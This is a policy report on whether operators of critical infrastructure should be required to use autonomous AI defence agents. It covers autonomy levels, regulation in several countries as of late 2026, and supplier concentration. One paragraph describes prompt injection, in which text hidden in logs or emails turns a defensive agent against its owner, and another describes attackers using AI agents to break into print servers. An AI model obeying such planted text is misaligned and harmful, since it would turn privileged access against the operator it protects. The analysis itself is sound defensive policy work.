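# Requiring autonomous AI defences in critical infrastructure: security, supplier concentration and shared failure

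## What it means to require an AI defence agent

A defence agent is AI software that investigates security events on an organisation's computers and can act on those computers itself, for example by cutting one off from the network or installing a fix. Most organisations are free to decide whether to buy such software, but that freedom is shrinking for banks, power companies, hospitals and other essential services. In mid-2026 the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington policy institute, urged Congress in *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* to pass a law requiring, or at least rewarding, the consistent use of AI-enabled defences. Some regulators are already pushing in the same direction.

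Attackers now use AI to break in faster than a human team can respond, which is a good reason to want everyone's defences automated. But a rule that puts a handful of products into every bank and power company may also give attackers a new way in, because each product has deep control over the computers it protects. It may also let one fault stop many services on the same day. The question is whether the benefit outweighs these risks, and whether the wording of the rule can change that.

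Since 2001, American law has defined critical infrastructure as systems and assets, physical or virtual, whose loss would have a debilitating effect on security, the national economy, or public health and safety, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure*. The United States sorts them into 16 sectors. An operator is the organisation that runs one of these systems. Much of the physical work now depends on software, including the electricity switching, sluice gates, dams and refrigeration that Richard Horne, head of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, listed in a speech covered in ABC News' *UK cyber chief says UK will face AI cyberattacks on critical infrastructure* (2026). A large bank can keep security staff on duty all night, but CSIS notes that local water and electricity utilities often lack both the money and the expertise to protect their systems.

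### One alert, from detection to repair

Suppose a hospital runs its own print server, the machine that sends documents to the printers on the wards. At three in the morning, an intruder breaks into it over the internet and starts copying the part of Windows that holds password secrets. GreyNoise, a company that studies attackers through its own network of sensors, recorded a campaign of this kind against print servers in August and September 2026.

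The first alarm would probably come from endpoint detection and response (EDR), software on each computer that records activity, flags attacks and can block them or disconnect the machine from the network. *Improving Detection of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities and Incidents on Federal Government Systems* (Young, 2021) describes EDR as continuous monitoring combined with "rules-based automated response". People write the rules in advance, setting out what looks suspicious (a print program that opens a command window, say) and how the software should respond. On the hospital's server, the activity matches a rule, and the EDR software sends an alert to the security operations centre (SOC), the team and tools that monitor the organisation's systems and respond to alerts.

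The next step is triage. SOCs receive far more events than people can read, so NIST, the US standards institute, advises filtering them by machine before a person looks (Nelson, Rekhi and colleagues, 2025, *Incident Response Recommendations and Considerations for Cybersecurity Risk Management*). Someone then has to confirm that an incident has happened and judge how bad and how urgent it is. Incidents should not be prioritised by order of arrival. For the print server, this means finding out what the machine does, whether a technician was working on it, which accounts had logged in to it, and whether the same traces appear anywhere else. The work is mostly reading and cross-checking, and at three in the morning there may be only one person, or nobody, available to do it.

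Containment means stopping the intruder from spreading. Nelson and colleagues suggest that operators consider letting their tools do some of this automatically, such as quarantining malicious software or moving an infected computer to an isolated network, provided that staff can still choose and perform these actions by hand. EDR can already do this, as can orchestration software, which collects alerts from many sources and runs "playbooks". The Australian Cyber Security Centre (2025) describes a playbook as a preset list of actions for a given event, such as isolating its source. It treats playbooks as a complement to human responders and does not suggest they could replace them.

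Repair is slower. The hospital has to delete whatever the intruder left behind, disable the stolen accounts, restore the server from a clean backup, change passwords and install the software patch that closes the known flaw. It also has to find every other machine with the same flaw. NIST says recovery from an incident now often takes weeks or months. EDR can remove a malicious file that it recognises, but people generally have to decide whether a patch will disrupt the billing system, or when the wards can do without printers.

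A defence agent takes over much of the work that fixed rules don't cover. *Cybersecurity AI*, a June 2025 paper on the difference between automation and autonomy, contrasts older scanners and automated tools with newer agents, which it describes as reasoning about their approach, changing strategy as they go and handling a wider range of tasks with little direct instruction. At the hospital, an agent could read the alert, pull the logs, see that a stolen account had just opened a session on the pharmacy's computer, isolate both machines, and then test and install the patch. Nobody had to foresee that sequence and write a playbook for it, so there is no playbook to read beforehand to learn what the agent will do.

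### Four degrees of autonomy

Researchers divide autonomy into different numbers of levels. *Cybersecurity AI* uses six, adapted from the scale for self-driving cars, and in 2025 still marked the highest as an aspiration. *A Unified Framework for Human AI Collaboration in Security Operations Centers* (2025) uses five, from manual work to minimal human oversight. The point at which a human decides matters most to anyone writing or obeying a rule, and four degrees are enough to show it.

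| Degree | What the agent does about the print server | If nobody is at the desk |
|---|---|---|
| Advises | Reports the break-in and recommends isolation | The server stays online |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the isolation and waits for a yes | The server stays online |
| Acts unless someone vetoes | Announces the isolation and goes ahead after, say, five minutes | The server goes offline after five minutes |
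| Acts and reports | Isolates the server at once and files a report | The server is already offline |

The large step is from requiring human approval to allowing a human veto, because under a veto the action goes ahead if nobody responds. In Microsoft's EDR product, an action that needs approval lapses after seven days and the software then treats it as rejected, according to Microsoft's *Automation levels in automated investigation and remediation capabilities*. An operator that chooses a veto but has no night shift therefore gives the agent full autonomy overnight, with a short delay before it acts.

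Some security software already acts without a person. Microsoft recommends full automation to all customers of this product, and has made it the default for most that joined since August 2020. The software then deals with malicious files by itself and lists what it did, and staff can undo its actions. These actions are narrow, and mostly affect single files. A defence agent with the same autonomy would have a much wider range of actions to choose from, so an error could have wider effects.

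Product settings can also be less restrictive than their names suggest. The intermediate setting, "semi", requires approval for some or all file removals, but Microsoft states that this setting also lets "automatic attack disruption", a separate feature that contains attacks, start without manual approval. An operator that doesn't want certain machines contained automatically has to exclude them. A rule that requires "human approval" therefore leaves much undecided unless it names the actions that need approval.

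### Why the agent needs privileged access

Privileged access means rights to read, change or stop systems that ordinary users lack. An agent that only advises still needs to read logs, running programs and lists of accounts. At the other three degrees, it must also be able to disconnect a machine, disable an account or install software. Without those rights, the hospital's agent could report that passwords were being stolen but could not stop the theft. Operators can limit the rights, for instance by keeping the agent off certain machines, but each limit removes some of the protection.

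The 2026 attacks on print servers show what an attacker can do with such rights. The program attacked, PaperCut, counts printed pages, but by default it runs with SYSTEM privileges, which give it almost complete control of a Windows computer. It also usually connects to the directory that manages accounts across the whole organisation. An attacker who takes over the program gains its rights. GreyNoise found that where PaperCut ran on the directory's own server, or under an administrator's account, the attacker added a new account to the group of top administrators. A defence agent would hold comparable rights on most of an operator's machines.

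Attackers can also take over an AI system through prompt injection, which does not work on a print program. They plant text in material the system reads, and the system treats it as an instruction. A line hidden in a log file or an email could be enough, since a defence agent reads both as part of its work. CSIS lists prompt injection among the kinds of attack already observed, including prompts that turn a defensive system against its owner, but still recommends wide adoption in the same report.

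### Four routes to compulsion

The most direct approach is a product requirement, a rule that operators must install a specified kind of tool. Young's memorandum is an example that predates the current wave of AI, though it applied to US federal agencies, not private operators. It followed a presidential order to adopt endpoint detection and response (EDR). Agencies had 120 days to analyse the gaps in their coverage, and they had to give the government's cybersecurity agency access to their current and future EDR systems. The memorandum named no brand, but it told agencies to match a common technical design, which favours suppliers whose products already fit.

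An outcome requirement specifies a result, such as repair within a time limit, and lets the operator choose how to achieve it. The hospital could meet such a rule with an agent, with more staff, or by taking the print server off the internet. That last option costs little and adds no new software with privileged access, but it would not satisfy a product requirement.

Short deadlines can erase this difference. To install a patch, staff must find the affected machines, test the change, agree on a time to interrupt the service and then do the work. People can manage this in a month, but only automation can do it across thousands of machines in a few hours, so a deadline that short requires automation even if the rule never mentions AI. Because the operator still chose its own means on paper, it is likely to be blamed, rather than whoever set the deadline, when an agent breaks something in the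 rush. This route is probably the easiest to overlook, since searching the law for an AI mandate will not reveal one.

The last route is pressure to adopt a defence agent without a rule that requires one. An insurer may charge more to an operator without an agent, or refuse cover. An auditor may put the agent on a checklist, and after a breach a court may ask why the operator lacked a tool that its competitors had. NIST's guidance is voluntary for private organisations, but an auditor could still use it as a checklist. Horne applied this kind of pressure in his speech when he warned that leaders who had "got away with tech on the cheap" would have to explain empty shelves and dark houses. Governments can also use their purchasing power to put pressure on suppliers. CSIS wants baseline security requirements to apply to all software that the US government buys and to every federal contractor,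 six months after officials settle the criteria.

### When one fault stops many

A single point of failure is a part whose failure stops everything that depends on it. If one cable carries all the power to a hospital, cutting it blacks out the whole building. In a correlated failure, many operators fail together because of a shared cause. Suppose ten hospitals each have a backup generator in case their cable is cut, but all ten bought diesel from the same contaminated delivery. In a regional blackout, all the generators stall, and no hospital can take in another's patients.

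Inspecting operators one at a time will find weaknesses within each operator but may well miss dependencies they share. Requiring defence agents raises the risk of shared failure through supplier concentration, the degree to which a few companies serve most of a market. If most operators meet a rule by buying from the same two or three suppliers, a faulty update or a stolen signing key (the digital credential that marks an update as genuine) can reach all of those customers within hours. The extent of this risk depends on the market and the rule. It isn't specific to AI, but agents built on the same model could also share its mistakes.

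### The speed of attack in 2026

On 31 August 2026 a probably Russian-speaking attacker created an empty workspace and downloaded PaperCut's security advisory and the versions of its software from before and after the patch. Comparing the two versions showed where the flaws were. Less than four hours later the attacker was running commands on a victim's server in Australia, and about two hours after that had full administrator rights over the victim's network. The next morning hundreds of AI agents, built on OpenAI's Codex software with a model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, began the main campaign and broke into at least 11 organisations in 26 seconds. GreyNoise counted 440 captured installations in 48 countries. At one American high school the attacker went from first entry to complete control in seven minutes.

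No committee can approve a containment plan in seven minutes, which is the simplest argument for defence agents. The rest of the record is more mixed. The attacker gained full control of only 12 victim organisations. Nearly half of the captured installations were in education, while 13 were in a category that combines manufacturing with energy and utilities, and eight were in health and social care. An ordinary web firewall stopped at least one attempt. PaperCut had published its advisory on 27 August, four days before the first break-in, so an operator that patched within the working week, or kept its print server off the open internet, was at little risk from the attacker's agents.

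However, four days' notice may become rare. Schneier (2026), in *AIs Compress Exploit Timeline*, quotes a programmer whose AI agents started with only a rough idea of an undisclosed flaw and found a way to exploit it well before the public patch came out. A repair deadline that starts when the patch appears offers no protection against an attack before then. Until the patch is available, the operator can only switch off the exposed system, or watch it closely and contain any intruder quickly.

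## What regulators require as of late 2026

By December 2026, regulators in Asia, Europe and North America had responded to AI-driven attacks with new rules and proposals. The regulators ask operators to write plans, test their defences, patch faster and, in Singapore, install a particular detection tool. None of the main rules or proposals requires operators to run a defence agent that acts without human involvement, though one from India comes closest.

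### India's securities regulator asks for a plan

The Securities and Exchange Board of India (SEBI), which regulates the country's stock markets, issued its *Advisory on Emerging Advanced Artificial Intelligence (AI) Tools for Vulnerability Detection* on 5 May 2026. The seven-page circular responds to tools such as Claude Mythos, a model from the American company Anthropic that can find unknown flaws in software and work out how to exploit them. SEBI sent the same ten-item annex to 19 classes of recipient, from stock exchanges and mutual funds to investment advisers, including one-person businesses.

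In item 10, SEBI tells all of them to prepare a long-term plan for using AI in detection and in "autonomous/agentic mitigation". For the hospital's print server, mitigation would mean containment and repair. SEBI doesn't define "autonomous", so a plan for an agent that waits for approval would probably comply as well as a plan for one that acts at once. SEBI sets no deadline or minimum content for the plan and doesn't say who should receive it.

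SEBI qualified its more immediate requests. Under item 2, firms should look for flaws with conventional tools and suitable AI-based ones "where possible". After thorough testing, they should also connect automated response playbooks to their alert systems "wherever feasible".

Item 4 is hard to reconcile with item 10. It asks for full documentation, impact analysis, structured review and rigorous testing of any change to a system, however minor, and that includes a patch installed by an agent. Either the agent waits for someone to review the patch, in which case it isn't autonomous, or SEBI will have to accept the agent's own review. Human teams face a milder version of the same conflict, because SEBI also wants them to install the latest patches on an "immediate basis".

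It is unclear whether SEBI's "advisory" is binding. SEBI's cybersecurity website, *Cyber Suraksha*, lists the document under "Advisories" and the 2024 framework on cyber resilience under "Circulars". Yet the document is headed "Circular" and has a circular number, and SEBI issued it under section 11(1) of the SEBI Act of 1992, which concerns protecting investors and regulating the market. The wording also varies. Firms "need to" prepare the plan and exchanges "shall" direct their software vendors to assess the new risks, but firms "may" include the capability of AI models in their risk scenarios. TaxGuru, an Indian website on tax and company law, wrote that the advisory "mandates" stronger defences.

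Item 10 most plausibly requires a firm to have a plan, because a SEBI inspector can ask to see it, but doesn't yet require the firm to buy anything. A firm that planned carefully but deployed no agent in 2026 would not have breached it.

### The Reserve Bank of India puts limits first

The Reserve Bank of India (RBI), which supervises the country's banks, gave more space to the risks of the banks' own AI. It sent one advisory to all commercial banks on 27 April 2026 and another to non-bank payment companies on 1 June. KPMG's *RBI advisory on AI-ACT&RS* (2026) summarises them clause by clause. In the part on attacks against banks, the RBI asks them to patch critical and exposed systems faster, record and approve every exception, update their incident playbooks for AI-accelerated attacks and rehearse with simulated breaches.

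The other part, which has about twice as many clauses, covers banks' own use of AI. Banks should know which AI systems they have and who owns each one, log what the systems do, keep a fallback, assess outside suppliers and guard against prompt injection. They may use AI tools for security work only through approved and controlled arrangements. An agent with access to systems counts as a privileged account and needs approval gates, so it is closer to the "acts after approval" row of the earlier table than to the rows below.

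Some banks answer to both regulators, because SEBI's list of addressees includes banks that handle share issues, and the RBI supervises those banks. They have to plan for autonomous mitigation while still requiring approval before their agents act. They can probably do both, for example by letting an agent isolate a laptop without approval but requiring approval to isolate a payment server. SEBI gives no guidance on which actions an agent may take without approval.

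On 1 May 2026, Regulation Asia's *AI Risk & Governance* page reported that India had also barred banks from using Mythos, the best-known tool of this kind, over security fears. The outlet called this pre-emptive guidance. Three days later it reported that the finance ministry had directed banks to adopt MuleHunter, an AI tool, after a fraud investigation exposed widespread misuse of mule accounts (bank accounts that criminals use to move stolen money). SEBI's circular asking securities firms to plan for agents followed the next day.

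The ban looks more like a pause than a judgement that AI scanning is unsafe. The Star's *India's central bank in talks with global regulators, banks to review Mythos* (2026) reported in April that India's payments authority and a small number of banks were seeking early access to the model to find flaws in their own systems before its wider release. *India Seeks Anthropic's Mythos AI for Cybersecurity Boost* (2026), from the news agency IANS, reported that by July the government itself was negotiating for access. American export restrictions stood in the way, and the national cyber response team was testing with substitute models that offered roughly 60 to 70% of Mythos's capabilities. Most Indian banks could not have complied that summer with a rule requiring the strongest available AI tool.

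The MuleHunter order requires the use of a named AI tool. The tool looks for fraud and doesn't defend computers, but the order is still an important precedent because it shows that a government will require a specific AI product when it thinks the problem is urgent enough.

The RBI added further checks on 3 December 2026, when it issued guidance on the risks of models that financial firms use, including AI models from outside suppliers. According to EconoTimes' *RBI Issues Model-Risk Guidance Covering AI and Third-Party Systems*, the guidance's principles include a board-approved framework and independent validation of models bought from suppliers. If the RBI applies this to security software, a bank would have to get a supplier's defence agent validated before relying on it.

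### The United States binds its own agencies

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June 2026. The order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), instructs federal officials and places no duty on private operators. It gave the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) 30 days to issue binding directives for civilian agencies and expand federal services that improve AI-enabled defensive tools. CISA was to "facilitate access" to security tools for operators "such as rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". Where appropriate, these tools would include "covered frontier models", meaning AI models whose cyber capabilities pass a threshold set by the National Security Agency.

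The order also created a clearinghouse where government and companies coordinate the search for software flaws and the distribution of patches. Operators and AI companies join it voluntarily. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy's analysis describes the order's framework for AI developers as voluntary and collaborative too. The order may therefore help a rural hospital get better tools, but it does not require the hospital to use them.

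CISA issued its directive eight days later. In CISA's *BOD 26-04* (2026), the agency defines a binding operational directive as a compulsory direction to federal agencies. National security systems, and certain systems of the military and the intelligence services, fall outside it. The directive replaces equal treatment of all flaws with four questions:

- Can anyone on the internet reach the vulnerable machine?
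- Does CISA's public catalogue list the flaw as one that attackers have already exploited?
- Can an attacker automate every step of the attack?
- Does a successful attack give partial or total control of the machine?

CISA publishes the answers to the last three questions for every catalogued flaw. Each agency has to answer the first itself, so it must also identify and tag all its publicly exposed machines.

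The hospital's print server was open to the internet, and the attack ran automatically and gave the intruder control of the machine. If the server had belonged to a federal agency, the flaw would have received the worst answer to all four questions once CISA had listed it as exploited. *CISA Orders Federal Civilian Agencies to Prioritize Vulnerability Patching by Risk* (Smith, 2026) reports that agencies must fix such flaws within three days. Agencies have 180 days to start meeting the new deadlines, a period that ends on 7 December 2026 if it runs from the date of issue.

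This requirement specifies an outcome rather than a method. None of the main actions listed in CISA's announcement (2026) involves an AI tool, and the announcement mentions AI only as a reason to act quickly. Agencies may delay patching low-risk flaws, which frees staff for urgent ones. In designated cases, they must also check whether an intruder got in before the patch, because patching doesn't remove someone already inside. Three days is tight, but a competent team could patch a few exposed servers by hand in that time. It could not patch thousands.

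The directive is also weaker than "binding" suggests. The law obliges agencies to comply, but SecurityWeek notes that the earlier directive on exploited flaws did not penalise agencies that missed its deadlines. An agency that patches late doesn't face the kind of fine a regulator could impose on a bank.

Nextgov/FCW's *Warner proposes overhaul of critical infrastructure cyber plans as AI threats rise* describes a milder proposal before Congress. Senator Mark Warner's Combat Emerging Threats to Critical Infrastructure Act would require CISA to update the security plan for each of the 16 critical infrastructure sectors within a year and reassess the plans every two years. The plans would have to cover AI-enabled hacking and deepfakes. Warner's office said that some had gone more than a decade without an update. As introduced in June 2026, the bill imposes no requirements on operators, but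 a revised sector plan could still recommend defence agents, and an examiner could then ask a utility about them.

### Singapore, Hong Kong, Britain and the EU

Singapore has the strictest of the new rules. According to *Singapore tightens rules governing critical services sectors to counter AI cyber threats* (Lee, 2026), a revised, legally binding code was due to take effect by the end of July 2026. The code will require operators of critical infrastructure to use an intrusion detection tool built by a centre within the Ministry of Defence. The tool followed an espionage campaign by the state-sponsored group UNC3886 against all four of the country's major telecom companies. It already runs in some critical systems, and the government plans to extend it to all 11 critical sectors, including water, energy, banking and healthcare.

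This is purely a product requirement, for one tool from one maker. The tool detects intrusions, but Lee does not describe it as able to isolate machines or install patches, so the operator apparently still decides how to respond to an alarm. The rest of the code concerns people and procedures. Every board member now shares responsibility for cybersecurity, whereas previously the board needed only one knowledgeable member. By the end of 2027, operators must also obtain the highest national security certificate for supporting systems outside their critical ones.

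Hong Kong's banking regulator, the Hong Kong Monetary Authority (HKMA), lets banks choose their own tools. In its circular of 2 June, *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026), the HKMA expects banks to check whether their defences still suffice against faster attacks, improve their response and recovery, and look again at the extra backup it recommends against destructive attacks. The circular does not require any AI product. Where it says "AIs are expected to", "AIs" stands for "Authorized Institutions", the HKMA's term for banks.

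A code of practice for the banks that Hong Kong designates as critical infrastructure came into operation the same day. It gives practical guidance on meeting duties set by statute. South Korea's financial regulator also preferred exercises to security products. Regulation Asia reported in May that the regulator would double the frequency of its unannounced mock hacking exercises.

Britain was still legislating in autumn 2026. The government tabled an amendment to its Cyber Security and Resilience Bill on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to help the government understand how AI-related incidents happen and prevent repeats. Secondary legislation and a consultation with industry are to follow, and any duty to adopt particular defences would have to come from those steps.

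The EU's main cybersecurity law for essential services is the NIS2 directive of 2022. Its article 21 requires operators to take "appropriate and proportionate" security measures, but names no AI tool. The recitals, the explanatory paragraphs before the articles, recommend that member states encourage innovative technology, including AI, for detecting and preventing attacks (recital 51), and that operators adopt AI or machine-learning tools where appropriate (recital 89). Recitals help courts interpret a law but create no duties by themselves, so an operator can comply with NIS2 without any AI. A national regulator could still cite them to argue that an "appropriate" defence now includes some AI.

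### The nearest precedent

Regulators already require one kind of security software that can act by itself, EDR. Since May 2025, New York's Department of Financial Services has required the larger financial companies it supervises to use EDR to monitor unusual activity, including an intruder's movement from one machine to another. They must also have a system that collects logs and alerts in one place. These requirements, in section 500.14 of the department's cybersecurity regulation (23 NYCRR 500), apply to companies with at least $20 million in yearly revenue from New York and either more than 2,000 employees or more than $1 billion in total revenue.

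The rule lets a company use other controls instead if its chief information security officer approves them in writing as reasonably equivalent or more secure. This moves the product requirement some way towards an outcome requirement. But officers who approve other controls will have to defend that choice if something goes wrong, so many would probably rather buy the product.

Young's 2021 memorandum, the federal precedent, binds only government agencies. New York's rule is a closer model for a duty on operators because it covers private companies, and it is the strictest EDR rule that does. But it requires software that monitors, so a bank could arguably comply with every automatic response switched off, which would leave the degree of autonomy up to the bank.

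The table lists the rules roughly from the most to the least binding.

| Rule | Addressee | Duty | Binding force |
|---|---|---|---|
| Singapore's revised code (July 2026) | Critical infrastructure operators | Use a state-built detection tool; whole board accountable | Legally binding |
| New York, 23 NYCRR 500.14 | Larger financial companies | Install EDR, or equivalent controls approved in writing | Legally binding |
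| BOD 26-04 (June 2026) | US federal civilian agencies | Fix the most dangerous flaws within three days | Compulsory; the earlier directive carried no penalty for lateness |
| Young's EDR memorandum (2021) | US federal civilian agencies | Adopt EDR and give CISA access | Compulsory within government |
| SEBI circular (May 2026) | Indian securities firms | Plan for AI detection and autonomous mitigation | Issued under statutory powers; no deadline or stated penalty for the plan |
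| RBI advisories (April and June 2026) | Indian banks and payment companies | Patch faster; control the firm's own AI | Advisory, with supervisory follow-up |
| HKMA circular (June 2026) | Hong Kong banks | Review defences, response and backups | Supervisory expectation |
| NIS2 recitals on AI (2022) | EU member states and operators | Encourage or consider AI tools | None by themselves |
| Executive Order 14409 (June 2026) | US federal officials | Help operators get AI tools | No duty on operators |
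| Warner bill (June 2026) | CISA | Update sector plans | None unless enacted |

### How guidance hardens

An operator that reads only the last column may underestimate the pressure, because guidance can quickly become compulsory in practice. The RBI, the bank regulator, sent its advisory on 27 April. According to *Assess Mythos Threat By June 30* (Kawale and Panda, 2026), by mid-June it had asked banks and other regulated firms for a board-approved gap assessment and a time-bound action plan by the end of the month, nine weeks after the advisory. People familiar with the exercise said it included AI-led tests.

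The board's approval turns the regulator's advice into the bank's own commitment. If the bank misses the dates in its action plan, an examiner who visits the next year can ask why without having to argue that the advisory was binding.

Consultants and auditors then turn the text into checklists, and can drop its qualifications. SEBI asked for AI-based scanning "where possible". Kartik Shinde, a partner at the consultancy EY India, told Kawale and Panda that firms regulated by the RBI and SEBI "are required to do a gap assessment" against the advisories, and he listed AI scanning among the contents without that qualification. KPMG lists the RBI's clauses under the heading "What is Required?", along with the risks of not implementing each one. Both firms sell help with closing the gaps, so they have little reason to tell a client that a clause is optional.

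Contracts can impose duties on companies that a rule doesn't cover. BOD 26-04 doesn't apply to federal contractors, but agencies must review their contracts so that contractors who run government systems can support compliance, according to the law firm Wiley's *CISA Directive Highlights Risk-Based Vulnerability Management* (2026). A contractor's next renewal could therefore include the three-day limit. SEBI similarly has exchanges direct their software vendors to assess and reduce the new risks.

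CISA's acting director, Nick Anderson, also strongly encouraged all partners, not only those bound by its directive, to adopt similar measures, according to Inside Privacy's *CISA Releases Binding Operational Directive on Prioritizing Security Updates Based on Risk*. AFCEA, an association for military and government technology, quotes the agency's view that most of its directives "can be used as best practices or requirements". Insurers can add public best practices to their application forms. They may come to ask about defence agents, though the only support for this forecast is that forms for cyber cover already commonly ask about EDR.

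New York has already moved from guidance to a binding rule on EDR. The Department of Financial Services said in its June 2021 ransomware guidance that companies should install it. In November 2023 the department required it of larger companies, with effect 18 months later. If SEBI's plan for autonomous mitigation followed the same timetable, Indian securities firms would have a binding duty around 2030. The RBI's nine weeks suggest that supervisors could act much sooner, although the same process would also make the RBI's approval gates binding.

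## The case for making AI defences compulsory

An operator pays for its own security, but other people bear much of the harm when an intruder gets in. If a water company's pumps stop, the company loses some income while the town goes without water. Economists call such harm to outsiders an externality, and it is the main reason to expect operators to buy too little protection if governments leave the choice to them.

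Whether this justifies requiring defence agents depends on how well they work. There is good evidence that AI can find flaws in software and repair many of them, but much less evidence about the agents operators would have to install, which guard their own networks.

### Why operators spend too little

As an invented example, suppose a water utility can buy a defence agent for $200,000 a year that would cut the yearly chance of a serious breach from 10% to 4%. A breach would cost the utility $1 million in repairs and lost income. It would cost everyone else $9 million, because factories would close and the hospital would have to truck in water. The agent would reduce expected losses by $600,000 a year, but only $60,000 of that would go to the utility, so the utility would lose money by buying it.

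| Whose losses count | Loss in a breach | Yearly saving from the agent (6% of the loss) | Price of the agent | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The utility's only | $1 million | $60,000 | $200,000 | −$140,000 |
| Everyone's | $10 million | $600,000 | $200,000 | +$400,000 |

The utility's manager would be right to turn the agent down, even though it would save the town as a whole three times what it costs. A rule requiring the utility to buy it would fix this, as would a large enough subsidy or a law making the utility compensate its customers after a breach.

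On the same figures, a requirement could cost more than it saves. Each percentage point of risk adds $100,000 a year to expected losses, counting everyone affected. If the agent lowers the risk by only one point, the rule costs twice what it saves. If the agent removes six points of risk but adds four, by giving attackers a new way in or by stopping the pumps in error, the savings only just cover the cost.

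In their 2006 review *The Economics of Information Security*, Anderson and Moore compare computer insecurity to air pollution, since people who connect insecure machines to the internet don't bear the full consequences. They cite the economist Hal Varian's observation that a person might well pay $20 for antivirus software to stop a virus from wiping their own hard disk, but not to stop it from using their computer to attack a company such as Microsoft.

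How much compulsion helps depends on how one operator's security affects the others. Anderson and Moore explain this with a medieval city. If each family guards one stretch of the wall, the city is only as safe as the laziest family makes it, and adding more families makes it less safe. A network of hospitals that share patient records may be like this, because an intruder needs only one badly defended member. A minimum standard for every hospital would then protect the group far more than better security at the best one. Two water utilities with no shared connection or supplier do not expose each other in this way, so the case for a common minimum is weaker and rests on the harm to each town.

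Insurance is a poor substitute for a rule here. Insurers could charge careless operators more, but attackers often exploit a flaw in software that many firms use, so many claims arrive together. Anderson and Moore argue that this raises premiums and keeps the insurance market small.

Buyers could also reward good products if they could recognise them. Anderson and Moore compare security software to used cars. If half the cars in a town are worth $2,000 and half $1,000, and only the sellers know which is which, no owner of a good car will sell at the average price. The good cars leave the market and the price falls towards $1,000. A regulator could help buyers by testing defence agents, but if it only required a purchase, operators would have to pay for products they still can't judge.

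### Operators that cannot staff a SOC

The argument for agents, rather than just better security, is strongest for small operators. A week has 168 hours, so staffing one security desk around the clock takes more than four full-time employees, or five or six allowing for holidays and sickness. At an assumed $100,000 each, that costs at least half a million dollars a year. A rural hospital with two IT staff can't do this, and an agent at the water utility's price would be far cheaper.

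CSIS expects that small businesses, power plants and water utilities will be slow to adopt better security practices without outside incentives, partly because they often lack urgency. Many also run old industrial control systems that need custom repairs. CSIS thinks improving their security will probably take technical expertise, funding and pressure.

If a requirement comes without money and expertise, a poor utility may well buy the cheapest product that complies and leave it on its default settings. A hospital that can't afford a night shift has nobody to check what its agent does overnight, so the operators with the most to gain from an agent are also the least able to catch its mistakes. Some operators could move their data to cloud servers instead. CSIS notes that small businesses that do this can expect the same standard of defence there as large corporations, although the connection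 to those servers remains a weak point.

### What AI can find and fix

The largest public test of automated repair was the AI Cyber Challenge, which DARPA, the US military's research agency, ran from 2023 to 2025. Seven finalist teams built systems to find and patch flaws in real open-source software, working without human help for about 143 hours. The organisers had planted 63 flaws, most modelled on historical ones. DARPA's *AI Cyber Challenge marks pivotal inflection point for cyber defense* (2025) reports that the systems together found 54 of these (86%) and patched 43 (68%). They took 45 minutes on average to submit a patch.

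DARPA also gives an average cost of about $152 per task, but this is not the average cost of a repair. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* counts any scoring submission as a task, including proof that a flaw exists or a verdict on someone else's bug report. The seven systems spent $359,000 in all, or about $8,300 for each of the 43 planted flaws they patched, with some of the money going on duplicated work. That is still little compared with the cost of an outage at a hospital.

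Zhang, Park and colleagues (2026), in *SoK*, examined the systems' code and the competition's records afterwards. About half the flaws were easy, meaning that a single standard technique could find or fix them under laboratory conditions. Reliability separated the winner from the rest. The systems that came second and third were competitive early on, but the records show no activity from them after the third and fourth of the seven phases, and the rules barred the teams from restarting them.

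Many patches were also wrong in ways that automatic tests missed. Zhang and colleagues gave the planted flaws to two AI repair agents and had two reviewers check every patch that passed the tests. The reviewers rejected 20 of 53 patches from one agent and 26 of 57 from the other. When a program hung because of an endless loop, for example, a common patch limited how many times the loop could run without fixing the cause. Most of the finalists' own systems did better than these two agents, and about four in five patches from the top two finalists were correct.

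Those two agents used a model from early 2025, and models have improved a great deal since. Anthropic's *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) reports that language models' scores on CyberGym, an academic test of finding flaws, rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. According to Cybersecurity Dive, the competition's finalists also went on to find 83 flaws in more than 30 commercial and open-source projects, including Android and Linux, by March 2026.

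AI seems to have improved more slowly at repairing flaws than at finding them. In *Frontier Models' Vulnerability Patches are Often F.L.A.W.E.D* (2026), Mierczuk, Michaels and Hoodlet of the password company 1Password asked two recent models, ChatGPT 5.5 and Opus 4.8, to patch six serious flaws. Few of the patches closed every known way to exploit the flaw without wrongly changing how the program behaved. The researchers deliberately chose complex flaws, so the result is weak evidence about routine repairs, but it suggests that an agent needs a skilled reviewer most when the flaw is complicated.

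Another approach is to prove in advance that a program has no flaws of a certain kind, so that developers don't have to patch them in a hurry. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) describes a project with a partner, Theorem, in which the company's model, Claude, proved security properties for 123 open-source libraries, which are ready-made components that many programs share. Such proofs used to take experts years. A proof covers every input within its stated limits, whereas the usual method of testing libraries with huge numbers of random inputs can miss the one that causes a crash.

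Those limits are fairly narrow. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) reports that the proofs apply to 239 test entry points, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of one type of chip running Linux. They establish that the program won't crash or misuse memory. A login check that accepted the wrong password could still pass, because accepting it would not cause a crash or misuse memory.

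Even so, proofs have an advantage over agents as a public investment. When a library becomes safer, every operator that uses it benefits after installing the new version, and nobody has to give another product privileged access. But a rule that makes hospitals buy defence agents would not pay for this work, because the software's developers do it.

### Flaws pile up faster than patches

AI now finds software flaws much faster than people can check and fix them. In April 2026 Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, a programme that gives selected organisations Anthropic's strongest models to look for flaws in important software. Anthropic also scans open-source projects and reports what it finds to the people, often volunteers, who maintain the code. As of 2 November, Anthropic (2026) listed 37,966 candidate flaws on its public dashboard. Outside security firms had reviewed 6,376 of them and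 confirmed 94.2% of those as real.

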